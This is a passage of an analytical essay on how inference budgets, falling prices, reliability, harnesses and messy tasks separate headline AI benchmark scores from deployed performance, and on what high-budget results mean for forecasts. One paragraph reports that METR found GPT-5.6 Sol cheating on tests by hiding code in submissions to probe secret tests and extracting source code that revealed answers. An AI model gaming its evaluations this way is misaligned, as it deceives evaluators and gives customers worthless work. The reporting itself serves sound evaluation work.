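Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so companies that host one compete on price and can't add much markup. The team therefore attributed the slower price fall among open models mostly to technical progress, and the rest of the overall fall to competition. They then divided out the falling price of chips. On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold yearly fall is the product of about 1.4 for chips, 1.15 for competition and 3.2 for better methods. On the AIME, the figures are about 1.4, 2.5 and 3.3 (calculated from their results).

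Chips therefore explain only a small part of the fall in price. The effect of competition varies more and can be sudden. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

Some of the better methods are in the software that runs the models. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The software therefore processes many users' requests together, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time.

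Agents need other savings because they may take hundreds of steps, and before each one the model needs everything that has happened so far. To avoid recomputing all of it, the software keeps the intermediate results in a cache. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes how operators send each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache, or copy the cache between machines, and move it to cheaper memory when the chip's own memory fills up.

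Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models also seem to be getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps, so some tasks that once needed a long chain of thought now need a short one.

A smaller model costs less per token. In distillation, a developer runs a large model on many problems, keeps the good solutions and trains a small model to reproduce them. For its 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek trained Qwen-32B, an open model, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same starting model scored only 47% when trained by trial and error, as R1 had been.

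The mixture-of-experts design also cuts the work per token by running only part of the network for each one. Gundlach and colleagues found that among open models, those with this design offered the best value at moderate and high costs, though they also tend to be newer and may have other advantages.

### How training replaces search

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is most directly relevant to the search-and-selection reading. The model attempts a problem many times, and software checks the answers. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model may produce on its first attempt an answer that once took hundreds of attempts to find. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search in a similar way.

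The pass@k formula shows how much this can save. To have a 95% chance of at least one right answer, a user needs

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. If p is 0.01, that means 299 samples. If training raises p to 0.5, five are enough. At 10 cents a sample, the cost falls from $29.90 to $0.50. If the training costs $1 million, it pays for itself after about 34,000 tasks, which a popular product might handle in an hour. The user also needs a less discerning selector, because half the samples are now right instead of one in a hundred.

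Developers can use the results of an expensive search to train a cheaper model, but only if the search produces some good attempts and the software can identify them. If each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of being right, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a right one. If none is right, the model has no solution to that problem to imitate.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared open models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one set of maths problems,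 an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 samples.

Training can make a model much more useful for a single attempt while reducing the number of tasks it can solve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 tasks in a set of 100, and no chance on the rest. Training raises that chance to 90% on 60 of the 80 tasks but lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 8% to 54%, while pass@100 falls from 80% to 60%.

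Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that many of the original models' late successes were lucky, with faulty reasoning behind the right number. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, as judged by another model, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even at large numbers of samples. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the reasoning by hand. They found valid solutions among the original models' answers to most of the hard problems they checked, so luck can't explain all of the successes.

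Other researchers thought the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. Afterwards it reliably solved some logic puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. On some of the maths problems, where the original model was already strong, the range of solvable problems shrank, as Yue and colleagues would have expected. The most plausible reading is that reinforcement learning can either expand or shrink the range of problems a model can solve, depending on how long the training lasts and how unfamiliar the tasks are.

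These experiments used small models. Epoch AI believes that reinforcement learning has let leading models solve tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not have solved with any amount of inference compute. It says the training does this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, these tasks are expensive to run when models first become able to solve them.

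The dispute matters more for (a) than for (b). If Yue and colleagues are right, a high-budget search shows roughly the limit of what this kind of training can make possible on a low budget, though everything within that limit is still a candidate. If their critics are right, training can go beyond it.

### Why the fall might be smaller or slower than it looks

The price series all rely on benchmarks, so training aimed at benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in price, as Emberson and Roodman acknowledge. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that such training can't account for the whole fall. That seems right, but Zhu's results suggest that the effect of such training could be large. Small distilled models are also brittle, which adds to the worry. Epoch AI expects that no amount of distillation will turn a model below a certain size into a strong general-purpose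 agent. The price of running an agent may therefore stop falling sooner than the price of answering exam questions.

Prices can also fall even if costs don't. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than their answers cost to produce. The open models provide a partial check, because most of the companies that host them did not pay to develop them and have less reason to sell at a loss. Their prices for a given score still fell more than 4.5-fold a year. On the AIME, however, the fall across all models was two and a half times as large, and the data can't show how much of the difference came from thinner profits, subsidies or technology that the open models lacked.

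A shortage of chips could keep prices up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, although the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. When companies can't serve all the demand, they have little reason to cut prices as their costs fall. The shortage might help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026, but Zhu did not test this explanation.

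The record is also short, since Emberson and Roodman's benchmark data start in 2023. Roodman and Bye base their comparison with electricity and batteries on a longer trend, but its earlier years depend on extrapolation and outside research, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Epoch AI warned in its reply to Ord that the decline might slow.

Even if the price of a fixed level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the price of finished work may not fall as fast. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article listed what their measure leaves out, including retries, the software that checks the output and the person who approves it. Suppose a report costs $4 in AI charges and $10 to have someone check it. If the AI charges fall 13-fold, the total falls from $14 to $10.31, or 26%.

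## How far is a headline score from what ordinary users get?

Claim (d) is that high-budget scores are a poor guide to deployed performance. The two can differ for four reasons. Customers may spend less than the tester did, need the system to work every time, or run the model in a different scaffold, and they usually bring messier tasks than a benchmark contains. In software work, the smaller budget seems to matter less than Ord feared, but unreliability and messy tasks matter a great deal.

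### What an hour of AI work costs

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may spend much less than two hours on a task of that length.

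METR gives each model a large budget because it wants to measure the best performance the model can reach. In December 2025 Ord asked how much that performance costs. METR's total spending didn't show this, since METR often kept spending long after a model had stopped improving. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that shows how the time horizons of several models, and of a human software engineer, grow with the amount spent on each task.

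Ord defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a budget of $20 per task gives a model a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10. In symbols, a budget of x gives a horizon of H(x), and the hourly cost is

x / H(x)

This ratio falls as long as a 1% bigger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. Ord calls the ratio's lowest point the sweet spot. He also marks a saturation point, where a 10% bigger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits the second definition is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten.

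| | At the cheaper end | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 an hour at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour at its sweet spot | $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 an hour | roughly the same |

By these figures, raising GPT-5's budget from about $10 to $240 per task lengthened its horizon from 45 minutes to two hours. The extra hour and a quarter cost $230, or $184 an hour (calculated), which is 1.5 times the engineer's rate.

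A buyer also has to pay for failed attempts, and half of all attempts fail at the 50% horizon. On Ord's figures, one attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, so each success costs about $1,050, compared with the $180 the engineer would charge.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend increasingly shows what is possible rather than practical, and everyday use will fall further behind it.

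Ord had doubts about the data, especially OpenAI's prices. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true figures might be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars supports this suspicion, since it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Longer horizons still went with more tokens on that chart, though. Ord also had data on only a handful of models, and some of their curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until its budget was nearly gone.

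Even if Ord's figures are right, the high prices may not last. The price of reaching a fixed score falls 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in about five months. Ord accepts that costs come down after release, but he worries that each new record will start from a higher price.

### Longer tasks or more lavish spending?

Greenblatt, who ran GPT-4o on the ARC puzzles, disagrees with Ord's reading. He distinguishes spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is longer. People also charge more for longer tasks, so he compares the AI's cost with the cost of a person doing the same work.

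Suppose last year's model could do one-hour tasks for $6 each, and this year's can do eight-hour tasks for $48. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but an engineer at $120 an hour would also charge eight times as much, $960 instead of $120, so both models cost 5% of the human price. AI can keep progressing this way without becoming less competitive on price.

Now suppose the developer instead spends $48 per task on the old model, which stretches its horizon from one hour to two. The AI then costs 20% of the human price, up from 5%. After two more steps like that, the AI would cost more than three times as much as the engineer.

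Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with the Mathematical Olympiad gold medals as a likely exception. He illustrated the distinction with invented data, so his example doesn't settle the matter. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) quotes a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models did better in their tests mainly because they could solve more tasks, and solve them more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens.

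METR's published records of individual runs provide a more direct test, and they support Greenblatt's position. At list prices, leading models' successful runs on tasks near their 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person would, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Time horizons also grew almost as fast when runs that cost more than one thirty-second of the human price counted as failures.

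Ord's figures are so much higher because the budget on his chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks use far less. Suppose raising the limit from $10 to $240 lets a model finish a few eight-hour tasks. Those successes raise the whole fitted curve, and the 50% horizon rises to two hours. Dividing $240 by two gives $120 an hour, even if a typical two-hour task still costs $3. In METR's records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29.

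The 3% figure is biased in the other direction. It understates the cost because it leaves out failed runs, and models tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them. At a 50% success rate, a buyer pays for one failed run per success on average. But even if a failed run cost five times as much as a successful one, each success would cost only about 18% of the human price (calculated).

On tasks like METR's, the models behind its trend seem to have been affordable, and ordinary users' smaller budgets explain little of the gap between the headline score and what they get. Ord's analysis is more useful as a warning about the high-spending end of each curve, where a developer pays a lot to get slightly more out of the same model.

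### When a person becomes the cheaper option

METR's newer cost data come from a task at that far end. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and concluded that each further 1% cut now takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and had continuous use of expensive chips to test their ideas. The chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

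The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs. Training times vary a little from run to run, and the agents had kept whichever versions happened to be fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to include.

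Each run had a budget of around $10,000. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4% for the same money (calculated). METR thinks a better harness would have made the runs cheaper but probably wouldn't have raised the maximum improvement much.

The human rate is uncertain, and METR did not test models released that summer, such as Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Results from agents working alone may also not predict how people perform when working with agents, which is how most researchers use them. But the pattern fits earlier METR tests, in which agents beat people on small budgets and lost to them on large ones. A customer with a small budget may therefore get better value from an agent than a developer trying to set a record does.

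### Succeeding every time

Pass@k rises with the number of samples because one success is enough. A company that uses an agent for routine work needs the opposite, since every failure costs it something. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is

p^k

The two quantities move apart quickly:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
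|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to a single job with ten steps if a mistake in any step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time gets about a third of such jobs right.

An agent's chance of success varies from task to task. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of them.

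This is fairly good news for a user who can learn which tasks belong to the dependable third. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. A sensible buyer would give the hopeless tasks to a person from the start. METR describes a cost measure by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues that similarly assigns each problem to a model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper after allowing for the model's failures.

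METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed four times in five. At release, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. For o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

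Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, by a factor of about four to five and a half. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If they double every four months, a fivefold gap is a delay of about nine months.

Many jobs need much better than 80%. METR fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. Following the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds (calculated). METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the answer. The 30 seconds is therefore only a rough sign of how much a demand for near-perfect reliability can take away.

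Even the 50% figures are rough for the best models. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left too few failures to show where its limit lay. METR now warns that all its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are still getting harder to measure.

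### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

The 37-point difference is larger than the roughly 29-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the same games.

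ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. But that score could understate what some customers get. A developer who builds on OpenAI's own features may get performance closer to the higher score, while one who connects Astra to general-purpose software may get performance closer to the lower one.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so its time horizons also measure the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can affect a model's honesty as well as its skill. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its basic harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that revealed the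 expected answer.

The time horizon that METR measured for Sol depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.) A program that passes by exploiting the tests is worthless to a customer, even if it raises the score. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so users with other prompts may see more or less cheating.

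### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can grade most of them. Work in a company often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Lee adds that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

These differences lower performance. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A company might not want to use a program even if it passes every test.

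Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete real research tasks of different lengths. From this data, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that the horizons predicted for METR's tasks from the models' general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

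Part of that difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and someone who already knows the code might need only a tenth of the time. If the tasks inside OpenAI are timed by people who know the code, that could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three for everything else (calculated). An employee who knows the project would still notice the full gap.

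Naam's comparison has other weak points. METR had not measured these models, so their predicted horizons are extrapolations. Naam also raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, and the size of the gap depends on how much he raised it. But the gap remains wide even after this adjustment, which favours the models. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

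Models show a similar weakness in office work with documents. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a test of professional document tasks devised by the data company Surge AI. An attempt counts as a full pass only if the answer meets every criterion on a detailed list. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon at its high effort setting, fully passed 33.4% of attempts. At medium effort it passed 32.8%, so the extra effort added less than a percentage point.

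A model can have a low rate of full passes and still get most of the details right. For example, a model that met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all ten in only about 35% of attempts. How useful the other answers are depends on how easily the user can find and fix the mistakes.

### What a report has to contain

Readers can judge most of these gaps for themselves if the tester publishes enough. Here is what a full report might look like for an invented model on an invented benchmark:

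| Setting | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, standard product settings | 41% | $0.60 |
| One attempt, maximum effort | 52% | $4 |
| 32 attempts at maximum effort, model picks the answer | 58% | $128 |
| 32 attempts at maximum effort, answer key picks | 74% | $128 |
| Solved in all 32 attempts at maximum effort | 24% | |

A press release could truthfully report a score of 74%, but a customer with the standard product would solve 41% of the tasks. The customer could rely on the model to succeed every time on no more than about a quarter of them.

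The most useful item is the score at several levels of cost, because the best setting depends on how much a solved task is worth to the buyer, and a single score can't show this. In this example, if wrong answers do no harm, the standard settings are best when a solved task is worth less than about $31. Maximum effort is best between $31 and roughly $2,070. Above that, the best option is to buy 32 attempts and let the model choose among them.

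Some developers already publish such curves. In May 2026, OpenAI showed how the chance of solving one of Erdős's geometry problems rose with inference compute. METR recommends counting every expense, including the chips used for experiments, and telling the model its budget in advance, since anyone would plan a day's work differently from a week's. Testers should also explain whether they stopped one long run at several points or made a separate run for each budget, because the two methods can give different curves.

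Evaluators should also disclose any cap on spending. The UK's AI Security Institute limited agents to 2.5 million tokens in one evaluation because agents without the limit succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The cap made the models easier to compare, but a customer who pays for more tokens might get better results than the published ones.

Reports that give a score based on several samples should also give pass@1 and the number of runs used to calculate it. They should include the results of all attempts, including failures, runs the tester discarded, and tasks the model didn't answer. At its high setting, the released o3 left most of the ARC Prize puzzles unanswered. If ARC Prize had reported only the accuracy of the answers it received, the released model would have looked almost as good as the preview.

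The report should also say how the final answer was chosen and whether a customer could choose it the same way. In the invented example, letting the model choose among 32 attempts adds six points to its single-attempt score. Gaining the next 16 points requires the answer key, which no customer has. If the choice relies on noisy measurements, as in the NanoGPT runs, the tester should measure the winning answer again before publishing it.

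Finally, the tester should name the exact model version, scaffold and effort setting, and include a run with the settings that customers get. That run may be impossible for an unreleased model, and the developer may not yet know what it will sell. The tester can then repeat the measurement after release, as ARC Prize did with o3.

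## What should a high-budget result change in a forecast?

A forecast that AI will be able to do some job by 2030 can refer to any of three dates. The demonstration date is when a system first does the job, at any cost. The parity date is when using the system costs no more than paying a person. The routine-use date is when most people who need the work done routinely give it to AI. For the original ARC puzzles, parity with the rate ARC Prize paid people came about 14 months after the o3 preview's demonstration. Driverless cars took 13 years to get from DARPA's race to a public taxi service.

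A genuine high-budget result settles the demonstration date. It also brings the parity date closer, but often by much less, because heavy spending can produce a result earlier than it would otherwise appear. Suppose a forecaster expected an ability to appear in 2028 at $50 a task, and a company demonstrates it in 2026 at $5,000 a task. The demonstration came two years early, but at 100 times the expected price. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it takes about 1.8 years to reach $50, so parity arrives only two or three months sooner than the forecaster expected. At the 75-fold rate seen for some brand-new results, parity arrives about 11 months sooner.

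The routine-use date usually moves least, because it also depends on reliability and on how quickly people change the way they work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. If ten interruptions of 15 minutes become five of 30 minutes, the person saves no time.

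### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. The forecaster multiplies the claim's odds before the result by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that an AI ability will be as cheap as human work within two years. A company then announces a high-budget success. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the ability will be that cheap in time, and a 30% chance if it won't. The success is twice as likely in the first case, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to about 67%.

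Unpublished failures can weaken this evidence. If the company made only one attempt, the ratio is still 2, even if it would not have published a failure. If it made five independent attempts with different scaffolds and would have announced any success, the ratio falls to 1.2, because the chance of at least one success is 99% if the claim is true and 83% if it is false. The probability then rises only to 54%.

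A hidden budget has a similar effect. Suppose the 60% and 30% applied to a run costing $500 a task. At $50,000 a task, the chance of success might be 90% if the claim is true and 75% if it is false, because enough money can make up for a weak method. A forecaster who considers the two budgets equally likely has to average the chances, which gives 75% if the claim is true and 52.5% if it is false.

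| What the forecaster learns | Chance if cheap within two years | Chance if not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt, budget published | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 67% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99% | 83% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Success in one attempt, budget hidden | 75% | 52.5% | 1.4 | 59% |
| At least one success in five attempts, budget hidden | 99.5% | 91.5% | 1.1 | 52% |
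| Success in one attempt, pass@1 already high at low cost | 45% | 7.5% | 6.0 | 86% |
| Success in one attempt, pass@1 near zero | 15% | 22.5% | 0.7 | 40% |

The last two rows split the success in the first row according to what a full report might contain. If the company publishes its score at every level of spending, and a single cheap sample solves most of the tasks, the ratio rises to 6. If the report instead shows that the model solves almost nothing without the large budget, the forecaster should end up below 50%, even though the headline score is the same.

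The starting probability should depend on how far the price has to fall. For a thousandfold drop in two years, the price would have to fall about 32-fold a year, which is faster than the average decline but slower than the fastest early ones, so even odds are reasonable. A 30-fold drop over the same period requires a decline of only about 5.5-fold a year, so the starting probability should be well above 50%.

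Repeated announcements can also mislead. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. But if a second company gets the same score a month later by spending just as heavily on the same method, its result adds very little information about the future price.

### What forecasts assume about cost

Few published forecasts mention a price. The most widely used trend comes from METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that if the trend continued, AI would within five years be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month. METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A success within the limits counts in full, however much it cost.

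METR has acknowledged that this leaves the budget partly undefined. The omission matters little as long as agents stop improving with more spending well before they cost as much as a person. So far, successful runs near the 50% horizon have cost about 3% as much as human work, so the demonstration and parity dates have been nearly the same on METR's tasks.

The horizon's doubling time matters much more. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, it will reach a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027 with a four-month doubling time, or in spring 2028 with a seven-month one (calculated).

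*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when METR's trend would reach a working day, week, month and year, but cautions that these dates do not predict when AI will replace software products. Its range of dates comes from resampling the models 10,000 times, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether METR's tasks are typical.

A forecaster can state the budget a forecast assumes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tentatively estimates that models publicly available in March 2026 had a 50% reliability horizon of between a month and several years on such software tasks, if the AI could spend as much as a person would cost. It estimates that the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

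The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The definition sets no price limit, so a company in a hurry could meet it while spending more on AI than it used to spend on salaries.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited new METR data and a faster doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months (calculated). None of their reasons had to do with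 the price of running the models.

A single parameter in the group's model may be a bigger problem than the missing price. METR notes that this parameter, which sets how quickly later doublings speed up, can move the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Even a hundredfold error in the starting price would shift the parity date by less than two years if the price fell at the average rate.

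Later in 2026 the group added two methods that take some account of price. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers finding the product worth paying for. The other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up at the time and a 20-fold one at the milestone, with the speed-up minus 1 doubling every five months. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19 (calculated). These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays caused by regulation.

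### Which questions set a price limit?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a rare example of a forecast with an explicit cost limit. The institute surveys a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In its survey question, a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is on sale and can outperform a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

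The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a system priced at five times the human cost would reach parity in under eight months, so the question is close to one about the date of price parity. But the question also requires much more of the system in other respects, so it is a poor guide to when any particular ability will become affordable.

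Other questions count a success regardless of its cost. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each. One proof would be enough, even if the search cost far more than the prize.

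Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two popular questions about general AI that also set no limit on spending. The easier one includes a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It limits how many past exams a system can train on and how long it can practise the game, but not its running cost. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can settle the question. The harder one resolves to the date when someone first describes the system publicly, even if nobody can buy it yet. Forecasters answering either question are therefore predicting the demonstration date.

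ARC Prize has stricter rules because brute-force search could solve the original puzzles with unlimited computing, as *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explained. The new leaderboard allowed large models and internet access but capped the cost at $10,000. ARC Prize wrote that "Existence proofs are powerful!" and hoped that a breakthrough on the leaderboard would soon carry over to its low-budget competition.

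ARC Prize still caps the cost of each run at $10,000, calculated at retail prices, and publishes the score from a single run. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers its newest benchmark, shows only systems below the cap and plots their scores against cost per task.

ARC Prize currently estimates that the o3 preview's larger run cost about 46 times the cap. Whether the smaller run would qualify depends on which estimate is right. It cost $2,680 by current figures, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put it at $200 a puzzle, or $20,000 for all 100.

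A cap of $10,000 is still generous, because on 100 puzzles it allows $100 each, 20 times what ARC Prize paid people. Chollet and colleagues required a score of 85% on the harder puzzles, at about $2.50 each, for the main prize in their 2025 competition. People take five minutes per puzzle, so $2.50 works out to $30 an hour, which makes this a fair test of parity with people.

A forecaster interested in parity could write a similar question, with a fixed score, a single run, retail prices and a cost cap based on human wages. The cost should also include checking the answers. METR describes the GDPval benchmark, whose cost measures include the time experts spend reviewing and redoing the model's work. A question about routine use needs different data, such as the share of firms that still use the system a year after trying it.

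### Have cautious forecasters been too slow?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, which is a reason to be careful about discounting expensive results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and it later checked their answers to 38 short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both expected slower AI progress than occurred. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

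Forecasts made since then have had the same problem. After a survey in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how long METR's best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Some accounts put it at about four hours.)

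The forecasters clearly expected progress to be slower than it was, but discounting expensive results doesn't seem to have been the cause. In 2022, language models had not yet produced any results like the o3 preview's for them to discount. The experts' 2026 forecast fits the older, slower trend, so a discount for cost isn't needed to explain it. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the experts' median. With a four-month doubling time, it reaches 6.4 hours (calculated).

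The ARC puzzles are better evidence for the objection, since the o3 preview's huge cost did not mean that parity was many years away. But those puzzles are unusually easy to train on.

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, though by less than the 2022 superforecasters had underestimated it. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and it later revised this to between 70% and 90%. This record is a good reason to assume a faster trend in what AI can do, but it doesn't justify treating a $5,000 success as if it had cost $5.

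### From scores to economic effects

Others distrust high-budget results for a different reason, that extrapolating from them may predict the next benchmark score but not the economic effects. Software development is the best place to test this, because AI is strongest there and companies have adopted it quickly.

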